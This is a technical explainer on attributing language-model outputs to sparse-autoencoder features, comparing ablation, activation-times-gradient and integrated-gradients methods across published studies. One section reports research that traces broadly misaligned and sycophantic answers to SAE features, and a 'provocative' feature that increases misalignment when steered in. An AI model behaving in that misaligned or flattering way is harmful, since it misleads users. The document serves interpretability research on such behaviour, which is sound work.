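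## Checking whether an active feature influences the output

Knowing which tokens activate a feature doesn't establish that the model uses the feature. The token-injection study, for instance, measured activations but didn't test their effect on the output. A feature can be strongly active without affecting the chosen output $y$, in which case there is no reason to expect the tokens that activate it to have high attribution.

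A feature can be active without influencing the output $y$ because SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction. A large activation means that the feature accounts for a large part of the vector at that position, whether or not later layers use that part to compute $y$. A language model also predicts a next token at every position. In "The soup was awful, so we sent it", a feature that fires on "soup" may help the model predict "was" but contribute nothing to predicting "back" as the next word after "it".

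The direct test is ablation. A researcher subtracts the feature's contribution from the vector at position $t$, runs the later layers again, and records the change:

$$\Delta_i(t) = y(x_t) - y\bigl(x_t - a_i(t)\, d_i\bigr)$$

A positive value means the feature was raising the output. The subtraction leaves the other features and the reconstruction error in place. Some studies instead pass the SAE's reconstruction to the later layers, which can change the output even when no feature is ablated. These studies need to compare the ablated reconstruction with the complete one rather than with the original run.

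Measuring how an active feature affects the output requires a separate run of the model for each feature at each position. If 100 features are active on every token, a prompt of 130 tokens requires 13,000 runs, so most studies estimate the effects and directly measure only some of them.

### Multiplying activation by gradient

The usual estimate multiplies the feature's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it:

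$$g_i(t) = a_i(t)\, \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i(t)} = a_i(t)\; d_i \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}$$

One backward pass gives $\partial y / \partial x_t$ at every position, and a dot product with each decoder direction then gives the estimate for every feature. Many papers call $g_i(t)$ the feature's attribution. It is a first-order estimate of $\Delta_i(t)$, so it assumes the output changes at a constant rate as the activation falls to zero.

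Suppose that four features affect an output as follows:

$$y = 0.1\,a_1 + 2\,a_2 + 5\min(a_3, 1) + 8\,a_4$$

| Feature | Activation | Gradient | Activation times gradient | Measured effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 1 is the most active but has little effect. The estimate is exact for features 1 and 2 because the output is linear in both. For feature 3, the estimate is zero, although removing the feature lowers the output by 5. The feature's contribution stops growing once its activation reaches 1, so the gradient at its actual activation of 4 is zero. Integrated gradients gives the correct value of 5. The gradient is 5 for the first quarter of the path from 0 to 4 and zero for the rest, so it averages 1.25, which is then multiplied by the activation of 4.

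Feature 4 has the largest gradient but doesn't affect the output because it isn't active. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) uses this difference to separate two purposes. The gradient alone identifies features that could change the output if activated, which helps with steering (adding a feature's direction to the model's activations). Activation times gradient identifies features that contributed to the output the model produced, so it is the relevant quantity for a comparison with high-attribution tokens.

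### Ranking features by influence instead of activation

*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces GradSAE, a method that uses this estimate to rank features. GradSAE computes activation times gradient for each feature at each token of the prompt, using the model's own answer as the output. It averages the results over the tokens and keeps the features with a positive average.

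GradSAE was tested on SQuAD questions that Gemma 2 9B Instruct had answered correctly, using a layer 9 SAE with about 131,000 features. For each question, features were ranked by GradSAE and by average activation. The top features in each ranking were then set to zero at every token to check whether the model still gave the right answer. Setting the single top feature to zero reduced exact-match accuracy from 100% to 94.8% with the activation ranking and 80.5% with GradSAE. Setting the top ten to zero reduced it to 91.8% with the activation ranking and 51.2% with GradSAE.

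They also set larger groups of features to zero. Each group had half as many features as were active on the prompt's last token, or about 51 in Gemma.

| Model | Layer | Accuracy without top group by activation | Accuracy without top group by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 9 | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 20 | 73.8% | 9.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 31 | 69.5% | 6.5% |
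| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 25 | 65.7% | 48.6% |

Removing groups of the same size from the bottom of either ranking left accuracy at 96% or higher. These measured effects show that the model depends more on the features GradSAE finds than on the most active ones. Exact match is a strict measure, though. At layer 20, the answers given after removing GradSAE's top group still had an average word-overlap score of 38%, which means many were partly right.

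In layer 9, only 18% of the most active features (about nine of 51) were also in GradSAE's top group. Shu and colleagues also compared the rankings for different questions about the same passage. The top groups by activation overlapped by 90%, while GradSAE's overlapped by 50%. The most active features mostly reflect the passage, which stays the same, but the features that influence the output depend on the question. The important tokens in the passage should also depend on the question, so strongly active features are likely to align poorly with high-attribution tokens for at least some questions.

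GradSAE loses information needed to compare features with tokens. It averages over the prompt, so it doesn't show where each feature mattered, and a feature that raises the output at one position and lowers it at another can average near zero. It also keeps only positive averages, which excludes features that lower the probability of the answer. Those features belong in any comparison with tokens ranked by absolute attribution.

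### Finding features behind misaligned answers

Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, used a contrastive version of the estimate to study misbehaving models. In one case, training on inaccurate health information had made a model broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of answers from this model, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer to the same prompt. If $y$ is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one, their score for feature $i$ at prompt position $t$ is

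$$\delta_i(t) = \Bigl(d_i \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}\Bigr)\, \bigl(d_i \cdot (x_t - \bar{x})\bigr)$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average vector over many prompts. This estimates the effect of mean ablation, which replaces the amount of $d_i$ in the vector with its average. For simplicity, the formula leaves out the SAE's encoder, so it can give a feature a score at a position where the feature doesn't fire.

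Activation alone can't distinguish the two answers. Both follow the same prompt, so the vectors at the prompt's positions are identical, and the formula's second factor is the same for both answers. Any difference between their scores comes from the gradient.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the scores over tokens and pairs and selected the top 100 features. They then steered with each feature and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. For comparison, they selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. The attribution-based set had more features that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and its features had a larger effect on average. They found a similar result using 148 pairs for a second model, which sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately.

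The same feature ranked first in both cases. The researchers call it "provocative" because steering with it produces aggressive and extreme language. Adding it to aligned models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, the largest increases for any feature in either set.

These results support using gradients to select features for intervention, but they are weaker evidence about what caused the original answers. Steering shows that a feature can produce a behaviour, but finding out whether the original answers depended on it would require ablating it in those 35 prompts. The activation-based set also came from comparing two models, so the two feature sets differed in more than whether gradients were used to select them.

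### Features that correlate with the output

Researchers often look for the features behind a behaviour by checking which activations correlate with it across many prompts. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows that these correlations generally can't determine what intervening on a feature will do.

In one of their examples, two quantities always take the same value, but the output depends only on the second. Both predict the output perfectly, so a linear probe on the first suggests that raising it by 1 would raise the output by 1, when changing it alone does nothing. SAE features can have the same problem. If a feature for "restaurant" always fires alongside one for "complaint", we can't tell from their activations which one the model uses.

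To measure how much this matters, they studied GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as naming capitals, finding antonyms and adding numbers. They selected features for each task with a statistical feature-importance test, then ablated each one and compared the measured change in the answer's log-probability with two predictions. The first was activation times gradient for the same prompt. The second came from a linear probe that predicts the log-probability from how much of the feature's direction is present at the last position.

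| Model | Gradient estimate has the right sign | Probe prediction has the right sign |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

The gradient results are strong evidence that a first-order estimate usually gets the direction of a single feature's effect right. The probe's results look worse than the roughly 50% expected from guessing, partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong and leave out ablations that had no effect. The probe uses only the last position, so it predicts zero for features that don't fire there. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, it predicted almost no effect for 29–37% of the selected features even though the gradient estimate wasn't negligible. A probe that averages over positions avoids most of these zeros but still tends to exaggerate the effects.

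For the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature ranked first in the statistical test hardly changes this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd changes the model's vectors only a quarter as much but raises the probability to 0.403, so that feature was suppressing the right answer. A gradient estimate is close to the measured change in both cases. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it illustrates the difference but doesn't show how common it is.

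The method also affects which features researchers select. Guo and colleagues chose up to ten features per task using one set of prompts and ablated them on another. Feature sets chosen by gradient estimates had larger average effects in every model and task than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. Their advantage over the statistical test was less consistent and held in three of the four models.

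### Attribution scores for a probe

Another way to score features is to train a classifier on their activations and measure how much each feature contributes to the classifier's output. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this for sentiment in SST-2 film reviews. They used an SAE with 32,768 features on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small and trained two classifiers on the feature activations at each review's last token. One was linear, and the other was a small neural network that used 116 features. They scored the features in both classifiers with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input.

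The three methods must agree on a linear probe. Its output is $f(a) = \sum_j w_j a_j + b$, so its gradient with respect to feature $j$ is the constant $w_j$. Measured from the average activation $\bar{a}_j$, gradient times input gives the score

$$\phi_j = w_j\,(a_j - \bar{a}_j)$$

Integrated gradients averages gradients, and SHAP averages the effects of adding a feature. In a linear function, these gradients and effects are constant, so both methods give the same score. Perfect agreement is useful for checking the code, but it isn't evidence that the scores are right. The methods can differ with the neural-network probe, where the correlations between their rankings ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

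To see whether the scores matched real effects, the researchers steered GPT-2 with each of the 116 features at the last token and measured the change in the logit for "wonderful" relative to "awful". The table shows how the scores, averaged over 2,000 reviews, correlate with these changes. An asterisk marks correlations that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Probe | Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with signed effect |
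|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All three methods | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41* |
| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |
| Neural network | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Neural network | Probe weight | −0.01 | – |

Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly conclude that agreement between attribution methods doesn't show that they identify the features that matter. But the weak correlations between attribution scores and measured effects are not good evidence against the methods, because they computed the scores for a probe and measured the effects on GPT-2's logits. A feature can affect the probe's output without affecting whether GPT-2 predicts "wonderful" or "awful". Guo and colleagues took gradients of the same output that they later measured, and their estimates usually had the right sign.

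Averaging also makes the sign of the signed scores unreliable. For the linear probe, the average score is the weight multiplied by the difference between a feature's mean activation in the 2,000 reviews and its mean in 100 background reviews. Both sets come from the same dataset, so the difference should be close to zero apart from sampling error, and its sign is largely random. The raw weight doesn't depend on this difference, which may explain why it predicted direction better.

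SHAP scores for individual reviews predicted the direction of ablation effects better than the averaged scores did, though still weakly. Among the features active in a review, that review's scores had an average correlation of 0.14 with the signed effects of ablation under the linear probe, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores. Under the neural-network probe, the figures were 0.09 and −0.44. The individual scores were no better at predicting the size of effects.

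In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed edited sentences by adding a clause with sentiment or deleting the word that carried it. They measured how well attribution scores identified the features whose activations had changed, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. SHAP scored 0.79 for additions but only 0.52 for deletions. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest this is because a deletion changes many features slightly. SHAP may also do worse on deletions because a feature the deleted word had activated is no longer active in the edited sentence, so a score based on its activation could miss it.

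### Features that recognise input and features that affect output

A feature's effect on the output can be quite different from what makes it fire on a token. Liu and Deng compared features' encoder and decoder directions with the model's own weights and tested some of the predicted effects by ablation. They selected features whose decoder directions favour a coherent group of output tokens, such as "freezer", "ice" and "cold". They ablated each feature in the prompt that activated it most and measured the change in the logit of the token it favours most. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of similar size that fired at the same position. A decoder direction that clearly favours certain tokens is therefore a good sign that the feature can affect those tokens' logits.

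Only about a quarter of features in the two Gemma 2 models passed the test for a coherent group of output tokens. Some of the others may matter because they direct attention. In the next layer, a feature can influence where its own position attends or how much later positions attend to it. Liu and Deng used the weights to identify features that specialise in each role, then ablated them. In nearly every case, this changed the relevant attention more than ablating matched features did, with median ratios of at least 43 for the first kind and 9 for the second. Such a feature may not favour any recognisable word but may still determine which word's information reaches the output. A calculation that holds attention fixed would miss this effect.

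These tests ran each feature on the prompt that activated it most and looked for an effect that its weights had already predicted. They show what a feature can do under favourable conditions. In an ordinary prompt, the same feature may promote a token that has no chance of coming next.

Cho and colleagues ablated single-token features, which respond to one word, in seven combinations of model and SAE. At each position where a feature fired, they measured the change in the logit of the feature's own token. In 178 of 208 layers, ablating single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than ablating other features of similar activation.

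Individual features can have small effects even when the difference between groups is significant. For features that respond to content nouns, the average change was −0.063, and only 13% changed the logit by more than 0.1. For features that respond to numbers, the average change was −0.522, and 58% changed the logit by more than that threshold.

When a feature fires on "soup", the test measures how ablating the feature changes the chance that the next token is also "soup", which is seldom the prediction of interest. Cho and colleagues selected the features partly because their decoder directions resembled the embedding of their token. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors for input embeddings and output logits, so such a feature should raise its own token's logit almost automatically. To check for this, they compared the features with others that matched the embeddings equally well, and the difference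 remained significant in eight of nine cases.

The effects also changed with depth. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating features in the last quarter of the layers reduced the token's logit 13 to 30 times as much as ablating features in the first quarter. But early ablations disrupted later layers 4 to 16 times as much as late ones did across the Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B SAEs. Early single-token features, which are the easiest to match with input tokens, may therefore influence the output mainly through later features.

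### Where first-order estimates fail

Guo and colleagues tested how large a change gradient estimates can predict by steering with increasing amounts of each feature. For very small steps, which changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, the estimates matched the measured effects almost exactly. When the step was as large as the feature's highest activation on the test prompts, the estimate was off by more than half its own size for 4–24% of the features selected by the statistical test. When the step was five times larger, the estimate was off by this much for 65–74% of them.

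Ablation removes only the activation that is present, so it usually stays in the range where the estimates worked well. Steering often goes beyond that range. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered at different strengths and found effects that no single gradient could predict. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was most active when the model denied having thoughts or feelings. They asked the model questions such as "Are you sentient?" and added or subtracted different multiples of the feature's direction.

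| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Steering in either direction reduced disclaimers, whereas a first-order estimate would predict more in one direction and fewer in the other. At +500, the model often replaced the disclaimer with talk of contemplation and introspection. Most of these answers were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 passed a strict check for intact text, compared with 89 without steering, so some of the change came from damage to the text.

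In a cleaner example from Gemma-2-2B, subtracting a similar feature reduced disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1% and raised the share of answers in which the model called itself "we" from 5.6% to 100%. The text was about as varied as normal. Someone relying on a label based on the feature's most activating passages would have predicted the fall in disclaimers but not the change to "we".

### How redundancy hides importance

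Redundant features can hide each other's measured effects, just as redundant words do. Suppose that features 5 and 6 each have an activation of 1 and affect the output through

$$y = 5\min(a_5 + a_6,\ 1)$$

Suppose two features each have an activation of 1, and the output is 5 times their sum, capped at 5. Ablating either feature leaves the output at 5, so each measured effect is zero. The gradients are also zero because the sum is above 1, where the cap applies. Ablating both features lowers the output by 5. Integrated gradients can detect this joint effect if it starts from a baseline with both features at zero and raises them together. The gradient for each feature is then 5 over the first half of the path and zero over the second, so each feature gets an attribution of 2.5.

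Cho and colleagues looked for redundancy by ablating a feature and checking how highly its token still ranked. They got the ranking by converting the vector to logits at the same layer, without running the rest of the model. With LlamaScope SAEs, the token's rank stayed within twice its original value for 96–98% of features. With GemmaScope SAEs, the figure was 62–71% on Gemma 2 models and 91% on the smaller Gemma-3-1B.

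They interpret high figures as a sign that other features compensate. But the rank would also hold if the ablated feature had contributed little, or if the reconstruction error contained the same information. They tested LlamaScope on Llama-3.1-8B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and GemmaScope on Gemma models, so the language model might account for some of the difference. Even so, if ablating a single feature from one SAE has little effect, that is not strong evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

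Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested three features in Qwen3-1.7B, labeled philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Subtracting 500 times any one feature's direction left answers to everyday requests intact. When they subtracted all three directions, some recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes in place of ingredients. An automatic check found this pattern in 7 of 72 answers. It found the pattern in none of 360 answers when they subtracted five other sets of three features, and in 6 of 2,400 when they subtracted random directions that distorted the vectors by a similar amount.

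Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features can replace one another but that the model needs at least one of them. The controls are good evidence that these particular directions matter. But subtracting three directions also changes the vector more than subtracting one. When they doubled the strength for a single feature to match that larger change, the pattern appeared in 1 of 90 answers, and the confidence interval for that rate touched the one for all three features. The method also subtracts the same amount from every token, even where the features are inactive. This can push the vectors far beyond the point where the features would be absent, so the method doesn't show what ablating them would do.

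Deleting "awful" from the soup sentence removes the input to every feature it drives, while ablating one of those features leaves the rest. If the features are redundant, the token can have a high output attribution even though no single feature has much effect. A study that first discards features with small individual effects would then discard the features that connect the token to the output. To avoid this, a researcher can ablate all the features that a high-attribution token drives, first one at a time and then as a group. If only the group has a large effect, the features affect the output jointly. If the group has little effect but deleting the token has a large one, the token may influence the output through the reconstruction error, through features the attribution missed, or through later layers that draw directly on other positions.

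## Computing input token scores through the features

A token's output attribution is the sum of its influence through every feature at every position and through the reconstruction error. For gradient times input, this sum is exact for any SAE, even a poor one. Some agreement between features and high-attribution tokens therefore follows from the arithmetic alone.

### The chain rule through an SAE

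Suppose an SAE takes in the residual stream at one layer, at every position. It doesn't change the model. It only rewrites each vector as a sum:

$$x_t = b_{dec} + \sum_i a_i(t)\, d_i + \varepsilon_t$$

The later layers compute the output $y$ from these vectors. A small change to the embedding $e_s$ changes the activations and the errors, and both can affect $y$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial e_s} = \sum_t \sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_i(t)}\, \frac{\partial a_i(t)}{\partial e_s} + \sum_t \left(\frac{\partial \varepsilon_t}{\partial e_s}\right)^{\top} \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}$$

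The dot product of both sides with $e_s$ gives the token's gradient-times-input score:

$$\phi_s = \sum_t \sum_i q_i(t)\, c_i(t,s) + r_s$$

Here $q_i(t) = d_i \cdot \partial y / \partial x_t$ is the output's sensitivity to feature $i$ at position $t$, with the error held fixed. The token's contribution to the feature is $c_i(t,s) = e_s \cdot \partial a_i(t) / \partial e_s$. The last term, $r_s$, is the influence that passes through the errors at all positions.

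The identity requires the SAE to cover every position of the residual stream, so that every route from the input to the output passes through the vectors $x_t$. If the SAE worked on the output of an MLP layer instead, information could bypass it through the residual stream, and the formula would need another term for that route.

The functions must also have derivatives at the actual input. ReLU has none at exactly zero, JumpReLU has none at its threshold, and TopK has none when two features tie for the last of the k places. Real inputs are almost never exactly at these points. Inactive features have a derivative of zero and drop out of the sum.

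Both factors must come from the same kind of gradient. If a researcher computes $c_i(t,s)$ with frozen attention but lets the gradient for $\phi_s$ pass through the attention weights, the two sides will generally differ.

Finally, the error has to remain a function of the input. Attribution graphs treat errors as fixed starting points, which removes $r_s$, so the remaining terms may not sum to the token's score.

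An accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee that $r_s$ is small. Suppose the vector at some position is $(5, 0)$ and the only active feature has decoder direction $(1, 0)$ and activation 5, so the reconstruction is perfect. If changing a token moves the vector in the direction $(0, 1)$, all of that movement goes into the error, because the feature can't represent it. The same thing can happen in a real SAE. With 100 active features, a small change in the input can move the reconstruction in at most 100 independent directions, while the vector itself may be able to move in thousands. The share of variance that an SAE explains is therefore a poor guide to how much of a token's influence its features carry.

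### How features can cancel

In the earlier example, "The soup was awful, so we sent it", let $y$ be the logit of "back" minus the logit of "away". Suppose two features fire on the final token, "it", and only "awful" and "sent" contribute to them. One is a complaint feature that raises $y$ by 2 per unit of activation, and the other is a disgust feature that lowers $y$ by 1 per unit.

| | "awful" | "sent" |
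|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the complaint feature | 3 | 1 |
| Multiplied by its sensitivity, 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Contribution to the disgust feature | 4 | 0 |
| Multiplied by its sensitivity, −1 | −4 | 0 |
| Sum over the features | 2 | 2 |
| Error term | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Output attribution | 2.5 | 1.5 |

"Awful" contributes 7 units of activation to the two features and "sent" contributes only 1, yet the features' sums for the two tokens are equal. The 4 points that "awful" removes through the disgust feature cancel most of the 6 it adds through the complaint feature. The error term therefore determines which token ranks first. If the output's sensitivity to disgust were −1.5 instead of −1, the features' sum for "awful" would be zero, and its total score of 0.5 would put it below "sent".

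A token with a modest score may therefore be the main cause of several important features. One way to find such tokens is to sum the absolute values of the products, which gives 10 for "awful" and 2 for "sent". Another is to ablate the features separately. Without the disgust feature, the score for "awful" would rise to 6.5 if the other sensitivities stayed the same.

The amount of cancellation depends on the chosen output. If the disgust feature affects only the logit of "away", it has no influence on the logit of "back", so nothing cancels when the output is the logit of "back" alone.

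### Agreement that the formula guarantees

The error term makes up for whatever the features miss, so the full sum equals $\phi_s$ even for an SAE with random weights. Checking this equality is a good way to find mistakes in the code, but it provides no information about the features.

Leaving out the error term makes the comparison slightly more informative, since the gap then measures how much influence the features miss as a group. But a close match wouldn't show that the features are meaningful. For example, a dictionary could have two features for each coordinate of the vector, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. It would reconstruct every vector perfectly, so the sum over its features would match the output attribution exactly. Yet these features would just be the model's original coordinates, which researchers introduced SAEs to replace.

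Agreement between a few features and the full attribution is informative, because the identity doesn't require any small group of features to reproduce the total. In the soup example, the complaint feature alone gives scores of 6 and 2. This preserves the order of the two tokens but makes "awful" three times as important as "sent", compared with about 1.7 times in the full attribution. The disgust feature alone gives −4 and 0. In a real prompt, a researcher could select the 20 features with the largest effect on the output and check whether their partial sum picks out the same top tokens as the full attribution. The model's 20 most influential coordinates would be a useful control. If they did equally well, the SAE would not have made the explanation more compact.

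The formula also doesn't guarantee agreement with firing positions, because the token $s$ and the position $t$ are separate. Both imaginary features fire on "it", but their contributions come from "awful" and "sent". Grouping the calculation by firing position gives a different quantity, the sum of activation times gradient at each position:

$$\sum_i a_i(t)\, q_i(t) = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} \cdot \sum_i a_i(t)\, d_i$$

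*Faithful Attribution in Vision Transformers via Feature-Gradient Gating* compares this sum with the direct score, $x_t \cdot \partial y / \partial x_t$, for the same position in an image model. The two differ by the dot product of the gradient and the reconstruction error, if the error includes the decoder's constant $b_{dec}$. The paper's SAEs explained 90.6% to 99.1% of the variance, but even a small error can matter if the output is very sensitive to changes in the error's direction.

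This gap depends on the error, whereas $r_s$ depends on how the error changes when token $s$ changes. In the example with the vector $(5, 0)$, the error is zero, so the gap between the two position scores is also zero, but the token's influence through the error can still be large.

### Why integrated gradients need a shared path

With integrated gradients, the chain rule applies at every point between the baseline and the real input. If $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input,

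$$\phi_s = \sum_t \sum_i \int_0^1 q_i(t;\alpha)\; c_i(t,s;\alpha)\, d\alpha + r_s$$

where $c_i(t,s;\alpha)$ now uses $e_s - e'_s$ in place of $e_s$, and $r_s$ is the matching integral for the error. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, introduced this decomposition for the hidden units of a network. They call a unit's share of the attribution its conductance. As *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains, adding the shares of all the units in a layer gives the input's full score, while adding one unit's shares over all inputs gives that unit's total importance.

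The multiplication happens inside the integral, so a researcher can't run integrated gradients once from the tokens to the features and once from the features to the output, then multiply the results. For example, suppose a feature is $a = u + v^2$, where $u$ and $v$ are inputs, and the output is $y = a^2$. As both inputs go from 0 to 1, the feature goes from 0 to 2 and the output from 0 to 4.

| | $u$ | $v$ | Total |
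|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the feature | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Multiplied by the average sensitivity, 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients for the output | 1.67 | 2.33 | 4 |

The inputs contribute equally to the feature, but $v$ makes most of its contribution late in the path. By then the feature is larger and the output is more sensitive to it, so $v$ should get more of the credit. Multiplying the two averages ignores this timing.

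Even a feature's total score depends on the path. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved that a unit's total conductance equals integrated gradients on the hidden layer, as long as the integration follows the path the hidden activations take while the input moves from the baseline. In an SAE, features start firing at different points on that path. A straight line from zero to the final activations would raise them all together, so it could give them different scores than the original path does.

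The proof also leads to a calculation that takes less compute. At each step from the baseline to the input, the researcher multiplies the gradient for a feature by the change in its activation since the previous step, then adds up the results to get the feature's total. This doesn't divide the total among the tokens. Dividing it requires the gradient of each feature with respect to the input at every step, which takes a lot of compute for thousands of features.

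With JumpReLU, gradients do not include the jump in an activation at its threshold, or the equal and opposite jump in the reconstruction error. These omissions cancel, so the token's total score is correct, but it is divided incorrectly between the features and the error.

It isn't clear that the extra computation is worthwhile in practice. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on 100 images by ablating filters, which are groups of units in an image classifier. The measured effects correlated at 0.79 with conductance and at 0.92 with activation times gradient. They point out that ablating one filter at a time resembles taking a gradient, which favours activation times gradient.

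Shrikumar and colleagues ablated 10% of a layer's neurons together in a network that recognises handwritten digits, and compared the change in the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. In one layer, the average prediction error was 255.5 for integrated gradients and 255.3 for the gradient multiplied by the change in activation. They warn against generalising from this result, because the simpler method can fail badly when an output has levelled off. Both experiments tested units' total scores, so neither shows whether conductance divides those totals correctly among the inputs.

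### Tracing a classifier's concepts to words

Several systems calculate parts of the identity. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) introduces ClassifSAE, which calculates the tokens' contributions to features in models that classify text. Its SAE takes in a single vector per text, which in models like GPT is the one at the token just before the predicted label. The researchers train the SAE together with a small linear classifier that must reproduce the model's labels from a few of the features, which they call concepts. This pushes the information relevant to the labels into those concepts.

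To explain a prediction, Le Bail and colleagues apply integrated gradients to each active concept and add up the scores within each token's embedding. Every concept fires at the same position, so the information about the words in the text comes only from the attribution, not from highlighting where concepts fire.

They illustrate this with a news report on Lithuania's Olympic basketball victory over the United States. A version of Pythia-1B trained to classify news labelled the report "World" instead of "Sports". Two of the model's three active concepts related to sport. The third related to world events, and its attribution was concentrated on "(AFP) AFP", the name of a news agency. They conclude that this concept led the model to choose "World".

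The explanation is plausible, but the scores don't establish it. They measure how the words contribute to the concept, and a full explanation also needs the concept's effect on the label for this text. One could check this directly by deleting the agency's name and seeing whether the concept stops firing and the label changes to "Sports". The names of two countries might be enough to keep the concept firing and the label unchanged. Le Bail and colleagues describe gradient-based scores as noisy and say that methods linking concepts to both the input and the output are still rare.

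The main experiments provide better evidence for the concepts than for the token scores. On the same news dataset, replacing Pythia-1B's vector with the reconstruction from the concepts preserved 99.4% of the model's labels. Ablating a single concept changed the label in an average of 22.1% of the texts where that concept was active, compared with 2.9% for features from an ordinary TopK SAE. A concept can pass both tests even if integrated gradients attributes it to the wrong words.

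### Two-step attribution in a clinical model

*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* connects both steps. It applies the method to ModernBERT, a language model trained here to distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. The framework first gives each SAE feature an importance score $\psi_i$ for the prediction, then passes the scores back to the input:

$$\Phi_k = \sum_i \psi_i\, \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial e_k}$$

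where $e_k$ is one coordinate of the input embeddings. This resembles the chain rule but has no error term, so it leaves out any influence that the features don't carry.

The weights also differ, because the chain rule uses only the output's sensitivity to each feature, while most of the methods the framework uses for $\psi_i$ include the feature's activation. Suppose the output is equally sensitive to two features with activations of 10 and 1, and a token would change both at the same rate. The token influences the output equally through each, but activation times gradient gives the more active feature ten times the weight. The resulting scores can still be a useful summary of which tokens affect the important features, but they don't add up to the token's output attribution.

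One of the framework's reported measures is how much the scores change when the input changes slightly, so lower values mean more stable scores. For patients with Alzheimer's, using an SAE hardly changed this value for activation times gradient, which scored 5.61 without it and 5.63 with it. When combined with a second network that merges the results of six attribution methods, the SAE reduced the value from 5.05 to 1.62. The scores also became less concentrated on a few inputs, with sparseness falling from 0.42 to 0.27.

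The second network's training objective includes stability and sparseness, so the improvement partly reflects its training. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a method that gave every patient identical scores would be perfectly stable but would not help explain the prediction. Deleting high-scoring tokens would better test whether they influenced the diagnosis.

### Tracing predictions to training text

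Yu, Ghosal and Gan, in *Correcting Influence*, use SAE features to ask which training examples influenced a prediction, and which tokens in those examples mattered. They build on influence functions, which estimate how giving one training example slightly more weight would have changed the model's loss on a test question. Their score for feature $j$ in a training example is

$$I_j = -\,a_j\, \frac{\partial}{\partial a_j} \bigl(v \cdot \nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{train}}\bigr)$$

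Here $\nabla_\theta\, \ell_{\text{train}}$ is the gradient of the training example's loss with respect to the weights after the SAE, and $v$ is the corresponding gradient for the test question, adjusted for the curvature of the training loss. The score is again activation times gradient, but the output being differentiated is now the match between these two gradients, which measures how similarly training on the two texts would change the model. One backward pass through this match gives the scores for all features.

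Yu and colleagues avoid an error term by running the model on the SAE's reconstruction, but the model they explain is therefore slightly different from the original. On a set of science questions, inserting the SAE reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct from 72.8% to 70.4% and that of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 77.6% to 76.8%.

They tested the feature scores by averaging them over training examples and ablating the highest-ranked features. In layer 10 of the Llama model, removing 25 features changed 55.8% of the answers, and removing 100 changed 96.4%. Ranking features by these scores produced larger effects than ranking them by activation, by frequency or at random. The SAEs were small, with at most 2,048 features and 256 active per token, so removing 100 features could remove much of the information available to later layers. The comparison with other rankings is therefore stronger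 evidence than the 96.4% figure.

Yu and colleagues score each token by multiplying a feature's influence by its activation at that token, then colour the text by score. They don't trace the activation back to the tokens that caused it, so if an influential feature fires on a comma because of an earlier "awful", they colour the comma, not "awful".

In one case, a medical question about low urine output after surgery was matched with a training example about a patient with heart problems. The same features highlighted descriptions of low urine output, low blood pressure and abnormal kidney measurements in both texts. The match makes medical sense, but Yu and colleagues offer it as a case study, chosen from questions the model answered correctly only after fine-tuning. They leave to future work the direct test of removing the relevant training signal, fine-tuning the model again and measuring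 how its answers change.

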